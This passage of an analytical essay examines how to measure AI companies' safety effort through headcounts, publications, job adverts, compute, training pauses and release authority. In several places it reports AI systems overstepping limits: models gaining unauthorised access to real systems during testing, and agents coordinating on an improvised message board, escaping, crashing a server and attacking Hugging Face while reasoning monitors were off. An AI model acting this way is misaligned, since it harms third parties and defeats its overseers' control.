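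They then wrote more than 60 rules for a computer to apply to the text of an advert. Some rules checked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a language model's answer to a question. They used the rules to label 50,000 adverts, then trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on those adverts. The classifier picked out 1.6 million of the 484.6 million American job adverts from January 2010 to February 2026, while the old method picked out 80 million.

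Some job titles identify AI developers more reliably than others. About 94% of adverts for machine learning engineers were for AI development, but only 52% of those for data scientists were. Counting every data scientist as an AI developer would therefore include nearly twice as many as it should. A count of safety staff based on titles could be too high for the same reason, since a "safety analyst" might study catastrophic misuse or deal with spam.

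The inference from adverts to employees is weaker. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita assumed that if half of the adverts in an occupation were for AI development, half of the people already in that occupation worked on AI development. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs. It would work poorly for estimating safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, where recent hiring has shifted towards sales, so the adverts no longer resemble the existing workforce.

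Their two questions would work well for safety, though. Someone counting safety staff could ask whether a role directly reduces harm from AI systems and whether it needs expertise in doing so. People would mostly argue about what "directly" means, which is also where the narrow, middle and broad definitions differ. But the counter would have to write down an answer for each job, which other people could check.

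Even an accurate classifier can overcount jobs that are rare. On a test of 108 adverts, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included 7 of the other 63. The results table swaps the two group sizes, but the percentages only work with 45 AI jobs. The test adverts came from a sample with extra adverts that mentioned AI, so they were harder to sort than usual, and the error rate on ordinary adverts must be far lower. Still, if the classifier wrongly accepted one in every thousand of the 483 million unrelated adverts, those mistakes would make up almost a third of the 1.6 million.

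Because safety staff are rare, misclassifying a small share of other employees can greatly inflate the total. Suppose a journalist sorted the profiles of 11,000 employees, of whom 373 worked on safety, and wrongly counted 2% of the rest as safety staff. That would add about 210 people. If the journalist also missed 10% of the real safety staff, that would remove only 37, and the reported total would be about 550.

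## Papers, job adverts, computing power and AI labour as measures

If headcount is a good guide to how much effort a company puts into safety, other measures should roughly agree with it. Outsiders can count what a company publishes and read its job adverts, and Anthropic has recently disclosed how much computing power it gives to safety. These measures agree with headcount only partly, and each is hard to define in its own way.

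### The share of publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tests a common view among people in AI safety that Anthropic ranks ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The author wrote a program to collect the title and date of every item on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of papers.

The author then used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. They rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title at 55% counted as much as one at 99%. For each company, the author fitted a curve to these labels to estimate the chance that an item published at a given time was about safety. The curve was a piecewise-linear spline, made of straight segments joined end to end, so the estimated share could rise or fall over time but not jump.

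| Company | Items | Period | Safety share over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | falling clearly |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023 onwards | rising slightly |

The study's samples are too small to establish a new ranking of the three companies, whose 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts, for example, come to about six a year. If three out of six were about safety, a 90% interval for that year alone would run from roughly 16% to 84%. The curve gives a narrower interval by also using data from neighbouring years, but this assumes that the share changes smoothly.

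The author warns against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two, because adding a paper to an index differs from putting a post on the company's website. The index is probably a better guide than a blog to how researchers spend their time. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work in other sciences, which lowers its safety share regardless of what the people who work on Gemini are doing.

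One reader also listed more than a dozen Anthropic safety posts that appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program had missed, so safety's share of Anthropic's research looks too low. Another pointed out that companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, so safety's share of what they publish overstates its share of what they do at every company.

The fall at Anthropic fits the headcounts, since alignment researchers were 42% of its staff in 2021 and are now a small minority. But the author suggests another explanation, that the people who build products like Claude Code have become more vocal. At OpenAI, the safety share of posts rose during years when, by Kokotajlo's account, its AGI safety staff fell by nearly half. A model that labels titles would count a post about content filters as safety, but Kokotajlo wouldn't have counted the people who wrote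 it as AGI safety staff.

A larger count also gives a share well above 3.4%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* draws on 9,439 papers about generative AI from five companies and six universities, of which 1,178 (12.5%) dealt with safety and reliability. This percentage should not be expected to match a share of company payrolls, because reliability is a broad category, the sample includes universities, and companies employ people, such as sales staff, who don't publish papers.

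### Job adverts and internal transfers

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the open roles at leading AI developers, including all four companies in Olson's count. They collected the adverts in early March 2026, about two weeks before Olson's column, and sorted them by type of work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
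|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

They give no share for safety roles, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many there could be. OpenAI's 21 open roles in chip development made up 3% of its list, so it had about 700 open roles in total, including about 50 in research. Some of those 50 were presumably for safety researchers.

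If OpenAI hired 3,500 people in the same proportions, about 245 would be researchers. To keep safety staff at 4.4% of its workforce, it would need about 155 of the new hires to work on safety. If all of them were researchers, they would make up nearly two thirds of the research hires, which seems unlikely. The real requirement is easier to meet because many safety jobs are for engineers and people who write rules, whom Denain and Hutcheson may have put in other categories.

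Job adverts measure planned growth, not existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing could lead to ten hires or none. The share of adverts in each job category is also hard to compare between companies. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs, which raises the share of its adverts in other categories. xAI had 27 open roles in human data, labelling work that other developers tend to give to outside firms.

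Adverts also miss people who move into safety from elsewhere in the company, as many at Anthropic recently have. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and gave some pretraining researchers work on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team could return to its old work once it met certain security criteria.

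Headcounts could have included all 150 engineers that month and none a few months later. If they stayed for eight weeks, an illustrative figure, they supplied about 23 full-time equivalents over the year. Only some of that would count as safety work even under the broad definition, which excludes privacy and keeping a service running.

The transfers announced in November look more lasting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If "dozens" means at least 24, the two groups come to about 125 people, a third of Olson's total for all four companies.

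Transfers like these change the balance between safety and capabilities work more than hiring does, because they shrink one side as they add to the other. Suppose Anthropic had 200 safety staff and 1,000 people on capabilities, or 20 safety staff for every 100 people on capabilities. Moving 125 people from capabilities to safety would raise that figure to about 37, while hiring 125 new safety staff would raise it to 32.5. The difference is modest at these sizes, but transfers also bring in people who already know how the company trains its models.

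It is unclear how the 125 divide between alignment and the other areas, so Anthropic's announcement can't update the narrow figure of 40.

### Computing power

Safety researchers need computing power as well as colleagues. Someone studying how a large model goes wrong has to run it and often retrain it. Without enough chips, they must wait or use a smaller model.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that its budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the real share at 1–2%. That figure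 comes through several intermediaries, but it is consistent with Kahn's report.

The promise was also vague. Quartz relayed one person's complaint that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, and the first would be four times as much. Even the generous reading would have shrunk quickly if the base stayed fixed at what OpenAI had in 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's budget becomes less than 1% of the budget three years later:

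0.20 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.007

After OpenAI closed Jan Leike's team, he joined Anthropic. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes his new job as almost identical. The move would not have changed a count of safety staff at the four companies, but the amount of research could have risen a good deal if Anthropic gave his new team the chips that OpenAI had refused the old one.

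Anthropic has since published a measured figure, apparently the only one from any of the four companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%.

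The 6% is higher than the 3.4% of staff that Mentat reports, but it is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute. If that were true of Anthropic, and all its non-safety research counted as capabilities, safety would take about 4% of its total compute. The 6% also covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety.

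Even a small percentage of a developer's compute can cost a lot of money. Josh You estimates that chips and related infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and 4% of that is about $400 million. To use invented numbers for comparison, 400 safety staff costing $1 million a year each would cost $100 million over the same period. Compute is probably the larger part of Anthropic's safety spending, and a headcount leaves it out.

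Measures of safety compute, like counts of safety staff, depend on what counts as safety. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The monitoring watches systems that OpenAI already runs, whereas the separate 20% it promised in 2023 was for research into controlling future systems. A company could truthfully report a large "safety" share of compute while using very little of it for research.

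Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job their chips run, including the type of work, user, model and chip-hours, and to publish the totals. They concede that a basic version couldn't verify a slowdown if companies had reason to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for measuring capabilities research, at 66% of compute. But if the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error would be as large as the entire share Anthropic uses for safety.

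The effect of extra safety compute also depends on where it comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge longer to build up, but the company also spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models.

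In Gan's baseline, moving chips from serving customers to safety work early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point under the best rule Gan tested. These results depend on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. They are a reason to ask when a company uses its safety compute and what it gives up to do so, but they are a poor basis for predicting the risk from any real company.

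### Time before a training run

A safety team can also get more done if it has more time before the next model arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Nolan reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

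Six weeks of work by 100 people is 600 person-weeks, or nearly 12 full-time equivalents over a year. A headcount taken before and after would show no change.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model to estimate that delaying pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use much of the time to find better methods and catch up afterwards. In the same model, waiting 14 days before using each new AI system to help build the next would have a larger effect. If Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic has said it will try such a waiting period.

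Lifland's two to three days measure how much later the world reaches a danger, while Amodei's six weeks measure how long staff have to prepare for one training run, so both can be right. Engineers securing the weights get the full six weeks, because the model can't be stolen before it exists. A researcher trying to solve alignment before AI systems become much more capable gains only the two or three days, which is almost no extra time.

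Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining some models and would have moved the compute to later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that someone inside the company would report it. Neither had evidence. The transfers of staff are a better sign of commitment than the delay because they are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

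OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of risk, and then paused some other model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If so, pausing work also helps to keep the headcount up.

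Extra time helps a company only if it has people and methods ready to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks today's models are capable enough to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though six weeks is a small part of that time.

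### AI agents as safety researchers

Headcount is becoming a weaker measure because people no longer do all the research. A team of 40 that directs thousands of AI agents might run more experiments in a week than a team of 400 could have run by hand a few years ago. McAleese and Olson counted only people, so their totals don't include the work of AI agents.

AI agents can already do some kinds of safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

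The agents could measure all ten failures. Agents are suited to problems of this kind because they can try a method, check the score, and try again as often as their compute allows. It would be much harder to automate work on a failure nobody has learned to measure, or one where a better score doesn't mean a safer model. The models were also small, and a fix that works on them may not work on the systems that companies sell.

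Choosing what to work on appears to be harder for AI than doing the work. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match the model's score of about 55 pairs, or beat it, about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

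So human researchers may matter most for deciding which of the agents' many projects should get compute and which results to believe. If that is the bottleneck, the number of people with good judgment still limits how much useful safety research a company can do, and a small headcount remains a concern. If models learn to judge proposals as well as experts do, compute will become a better measure than headcount.

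AI labour also multiplies the work of people on the other side. If S people work on safety and C on capabilities, and AI multiplies their output by *a* and *b*, then

safety work ÷ capabilities work = (S ÷ C) × (*a* ÷ *b*)

If a developer has one safety employee for every 15 people on capabilities and AI makes both groups ten times as productive, the ratio of effective labour stays at 1 to 15. If AI doubles the output of safety staff but triples that of capabilities staff, the ratio worsens to 1 to 22.5, even though headcounts are unchanged.

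There is some reason to fear that *b* is larger. Companies can measure many capabilities directly, for example by testing whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and agents do best on work with a clear score. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. AI-driven work used 12% of Anthropic's research compute in July, twice the share that went to safety, although the two categories may overlap. Knowing how much of that 12% was safety research would be more informative than another count of the people directing it.

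## Arguments that rest on the figure

### Whether a small share shows neglect

Olson used her count as evidence that AI companies neglect safety, and she called the imbalance "disturbing". Her argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because whether 2% or 5% of employees work on safety, at least 95% do something else at companies whose leaders warn that the technology could be dangerous.

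Many employees at the major developers sell the product or run the offices, so we should expect a low share to work on safety at a large company. There is also no agreed share to compare it with.

An established industry such as aviation, nuclear power or pharmaceuticals might serve as a benchmark, but only if the jobs counted were comparable. At a drug company, the people who collect reports of side effects do something like trust and safety work. Clinical trials often test both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, so it is unclear how much of the staff's time to count as safety work. An engineer who designs an aircraft wing to survive turbulence is doing safety work, but may not belong to a safety department. Regulators in these industries also employ inspectors, whom a company headcount would leave out.

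In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, explained why companies do less about safety than they could. He said Google could do many things to improve safety but can do only a few at a time, because each takes so long to put in place. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, although he believes they do care.

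If he is right, doubling the safety staff at Google DeepMind would not double the number of safety improvements in Gemini. The company could still be neglecting safety, because its managers decide how fast to release models and how much speed or quality to give up for safety. Those choices help determine how many improvements fit into Gemini.

So the low share is weak evidence for Olson's conclusion, which may still be right. In one week of July, Anthropic gave 6% of its research compute to safety. That figure also supports Olson's conclusion, and it isn't lowered by counting sales staff.

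### Safety as everyone's job

A company with few safety specialists can argue that counting them misses much of its safety work because, as in aircraft design, safety is part of everyone's job. Shah's description of how Google builds Gemini supports this. Google has to produce a single set of weights that follows instructions, answers quickly, works in many languages and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly make others worse. The people who train the model are well placed to notice this, so making them responsible for safety may achieve more than setting up a separate team whose proposals they keep turning down.

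Duties spread across many people are hard to verify and easy to drop. Suppose a company closes a safety team of 20 and asks 200 engineers to spend a tenth of their time on the same work. On paper, it still has the equivalent of 20 full-time safety staff. If a launch is running late and the engineers cut their safety work to one hour in a 40-hour week, that falls to five, but the organisation chart doesn't show the change.

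Deadlines put pressure even on the specialists. Shah said that launch schedules matter a great deal at a company, so requiring tests before a launch gives staff a strong incentive to make the tests quick. His team can ask for more time, but only up to a point. An engineer with a feature to finish and a safety task on the side is in a weaker position to do so.

Companies have also used this argument when closing a team. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a sequence its author had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and supports them for a while, then executives lose interest and cut the team's funding. Some members protest in public. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

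OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a useful test case because several groups of staff saw part of the problem beforehand. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on how OpenAI has kept its promises to state regulators, sets out the sequence. As early as May, a team noticed that AI agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

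This looks like dilution, with each group handling the part in front of it. But OpenAI still had its Preparedness team at the time, and those specialists on catastrophic risk didn't prevent the attack either. The team's reported break-up came later, at the end of July.

To tell whether a reorganisation integrated safety work or diluted it, an outsider would want to know how many hours people spent on safety before and after, and who is now responsible for each risk. But records of hours are easy to inflate. Shah objects to judging companies by what they put in, because it rewards them for looking good, and this objection also applies to headcounts. In his example, a company boasts of spending 1,000 hours examining a model, though its staff ignored everything they found.

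The last few weeks before a delayed launch would probably reveal more about whether safety is integrated or diluted than a year of staff records, because what happened to the work is harder to fake. If safety is integrated, the planned tests should still take place when the release is late, and some should lead to a change in the model or the release date. If it is diluted, the tests will shrink as the deadline approaches, and the results will rarely change anything.

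Outsiders can't see those weeks unless a company gives them access. Shah favours independent auditors with real access, and would settle for better scorecards in the meantime. His favourite scorecard, AI Lab Watch, was the work of one man, who Shah thought spent about half his time on it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft US bill that would require developers to hire licensed auditors. The auditors would judge whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its efforts are adequate. If they checked only the first, they could pass a company whose framework was undemanding.

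### Whether a few hundred people are enough

A company that isn't neglecting safety by any ordinary standard might still have too few people for the task. The developers are trying to build systems more capable than their own staff, and methods for controlling such systems are imperfect. The same few hundred people may also have to deal with everyday misuse.

Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* argued about what to compare the numbers with. One suggested the climate change workforce, to hint at how "puny" the AI safety field is. Another objected that the official definition of green jobs doesn't describe research jobs. McAleese thought almost any comparison was possible, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and Newton discovered the law of gravitation by himself. He offered four projects that he considered closer to AI safety.

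| Project | People, by McAleese's figures |
|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | about 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, from 1994 | about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators worldwide |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, from 2006 | about 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTEs in all |
| Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | about 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 FTEs in manufacturing and logistics |

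He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

The figures came from ChatGPT with web search, and McAleese gave no sources for them, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at most. The CERN row looks mislabelled, because most of CERN's own staff are engineers, technicians and administrators, and most of the physicists who use its machines work for universities elsewhere. CERN has about three times as many people as McAleese's estimate for the whole AI safety field, or more than 16 times as many if those physicists are counted.

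The genome figure raises a different problem, because it probably includes everyone who took part at some point in 13 years. If all 3,000 had worked full-time throughout, the project would have used

3,000 × 13 = 39,000 person-years

Olson's 373 people would need about 105 years to do that much work, and the 1,100 FTEs in McAleese's count of the field would need about 35. If the average number at work was only a third as high, the times fall to about 35 and 12 years.

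Even at face value, these comparisons don't support an estimate of a few hundred, because the smallest number of researchers in the table is more than five times Olson's total. They fit much better with the 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand people across the whole field, most of whom work outside the four companies.

The genome project also had a clear endpoint and could divide the work between centres, whereas nobody can yet say what a finished solution to alignment would look like. ITER had a clear goal and several thousand people, and is still unfinished after 20 years. One reader replied to McAleese that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. That seems right, and it is a better argument for hiring than any of the comparisons with other projects.

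However, a very small group can sometimes change what a large company does. When asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted models. One method is to have a weaker model that the developer trusts check a more powerful model's actions. McAleese estimated that Redwood, a non-profit, had 10 full-time equivalent staff.

Putting the idea into practice takes more people. Google was hiring security engineers for it when Shah spoke. He said his team's bottleneck had moved from working out what to do to getting it done, so it increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it". Hiring fixes a shortage of software engineers more easily than a shortage of ideas, so staff size matters more than the Redwood example suggests.

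The number of people needed also depends on how hard the problem is. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, most people working on AI safety think that AI systems will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's without a massive effort to prevent it. Shah finds this plausible but has seen no compelling argument that it happens by default. He also expects AI to speed up technical safety research about as much as capabilities research, if companies are willing to use the compute for it. He worries more that governance won't keep up. Someone who shares his view could accept a few hundred technical staff at the companies and want many more people in government, while someone who holds the majority view might think even a few thousand technical staff are too few.

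### Who can delay a release

Safety teams' authority may matter more than their size. The question listeners most often sent in for Shah's interview was whether his team can veto training or releasing a model.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team's role is advisory, and that if Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. In practice, Shah would take a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who was then also helping to lead Gemini's post-training. If she agreed, she would pass a recommendation against the launch further up. But Shah said Google won't release a model that does badly enough on some product safety tests, which it runs before every launch. These check, for example, whether the model will incite violence or help someone write a suicide note.

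Shah dislikes the question because it treats the safety team and the company as opponents. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. That works well when they want the information and are able to act on it, but a veto is meant for when they don't want it or can't act on it.

He still believes that company safety teams are probably the "biggest force" in making AI systems safe at a technical level. He runs such a team and was making a recruitment pitch, but the claim is plausible because only people inside the company can build a safeguard into the model, even if outsiders invented it.

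OpenAI has given formal power to a much smaller group, Kolter's safety and security committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases. In SecurityWeek's version of the same story, Kolter put it more mildly, saying the committee could "request delays" until OpenAI had met certain conditions. He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. By the time of the trial in May 2026, he could point to two formal requests. He added that the committee had many other times asked for more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model, and he reported no pushback.

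These four people would barely change a headcount, but they may have affected OpenAI's releases more than most of its 200 safety staff. However, they can't delay a model over a danger that nobody has reported to them, so their authority depends on having enough people below them to look for problems and report them. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

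Governments can delay releases as well. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 while US officials reviewed its security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A count of company safety staff excludes government officials, yet they delayed or restricted models at two of the four companies within weeks.

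The companies' leaders can also stop work themselves. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Both did so after their models took unauthorised actions, so the pauses are better evidence that leaders respond to incidents than that they heed warnings. Competition makes it harder to act early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does badly by holding back alone.

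Finally, employees have some power if enough of them act together, and most of them don't work on safety. In July 2026, staff at the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 533 names from Anthropic alone, more than Olson's total for all four companies. They include a recruiter and an account executive as well as safety researchers.

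Signing a statement is easier than refusing to work, and staff can also press for less caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer presents his return as a victory for the ordinary start-up over the slow and cautious laboratory. In a crisis, the views of the 96% of the workforce who don't work on safety may therefore matter more than the number who do.

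### Whether more safety staff could do harm

All of these arguments assume that safety staff do some good. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that researchers who take safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do more harm than good on average. He thought they had no hope of keeping up with the models' growing complexity. He also thought their methods would help turn the models into products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities might inspire colleagues to build those capabilities. Managers under competitive pressure could move the researchers to other work. In his view, their presence would also make the company look responsible, helping it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

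If he is right, a rise in Olson's figure would be bad news. Some of his concerns are well founded, since RLHF began as safety research and now helps chatbots sell. Others in the field share his worry about racing. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews in which people in AI safety were asked about the movement's mistakes. Common answers included its support for the leading companies and the race that resulted. The interviewer warned that the sample wasn't necessarily representative.

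Derek Shiller replied to the post by asking whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt said it depended on the work. He would welcome people who narrowed what the systems are for, as engineers do with other machines, but he wanted companies to stop hiring for roles that were close to ceremonial. He would rather the companies admitted openly that they were scaling up recklessly.

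Shiller doubted that the work was ceremonial and gave reasons to take even a ceremonial job. Someone inside can learn what the company is doing and use that knowledge later in their career. They can blow the whistle or leave a paper trail, and will already be in place if the company's internal politics change. He also thought that capabilities researchers would take the risks of AI more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who worried about those risks.

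There is some evidence against the lunch argument. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about safety, and Shah said that when it asked what had changed their minds, all but one of the answers named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. That result gives no evidence that a worried colleague makes much difference, though people may underrate how much their colleagues influence them.

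Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux. If employees exposed bad practice, he would have some hope that safety researchers inside the companies did more good than harm, and he asked when they would do it if not now. Four months later, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI. The letter only partly met his test, because Platformer found just one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. It concerned Microsoft's testing of a new version of GPT-4, and Microsoft denied it. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more.

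Remmelt also criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at these companies, some of which had little to do with safety. Benjamin Hilton, who made its 2023 estimate of the field, replied that working at an AI company could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. His colleague Conor Barnes said the organisation had removed one of the listings and restored missing links to its article on the pros and cons of working at AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a position between Remmelt's and Hilton's. 80,000 Hours' *Bonus* episode on disagreements about AGI describes him as against working at AI companies "except in some safety roles".

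One person's refusal is unlikely to deprive a company of the cover that safety staff provide, because the company can hire somebody else, who may care less about the risks. Refusal works only if enough people join in to keep the posts empty, which is presumably why Remmelt pressured an organisation that advises thousands of job-seekers. Even then, the company might carry on without them. xAI had a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025 and kept developing Grok, so a company evidently doesn't need a respectable safety staff to keep competing.

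The argument from cover is most convincing for a researcher whose papers the company publicises but whose advice it ignores. It is hard to apply to engineers who stop a chatbot from producing sexual images of children or who protect the model's weights from theft.
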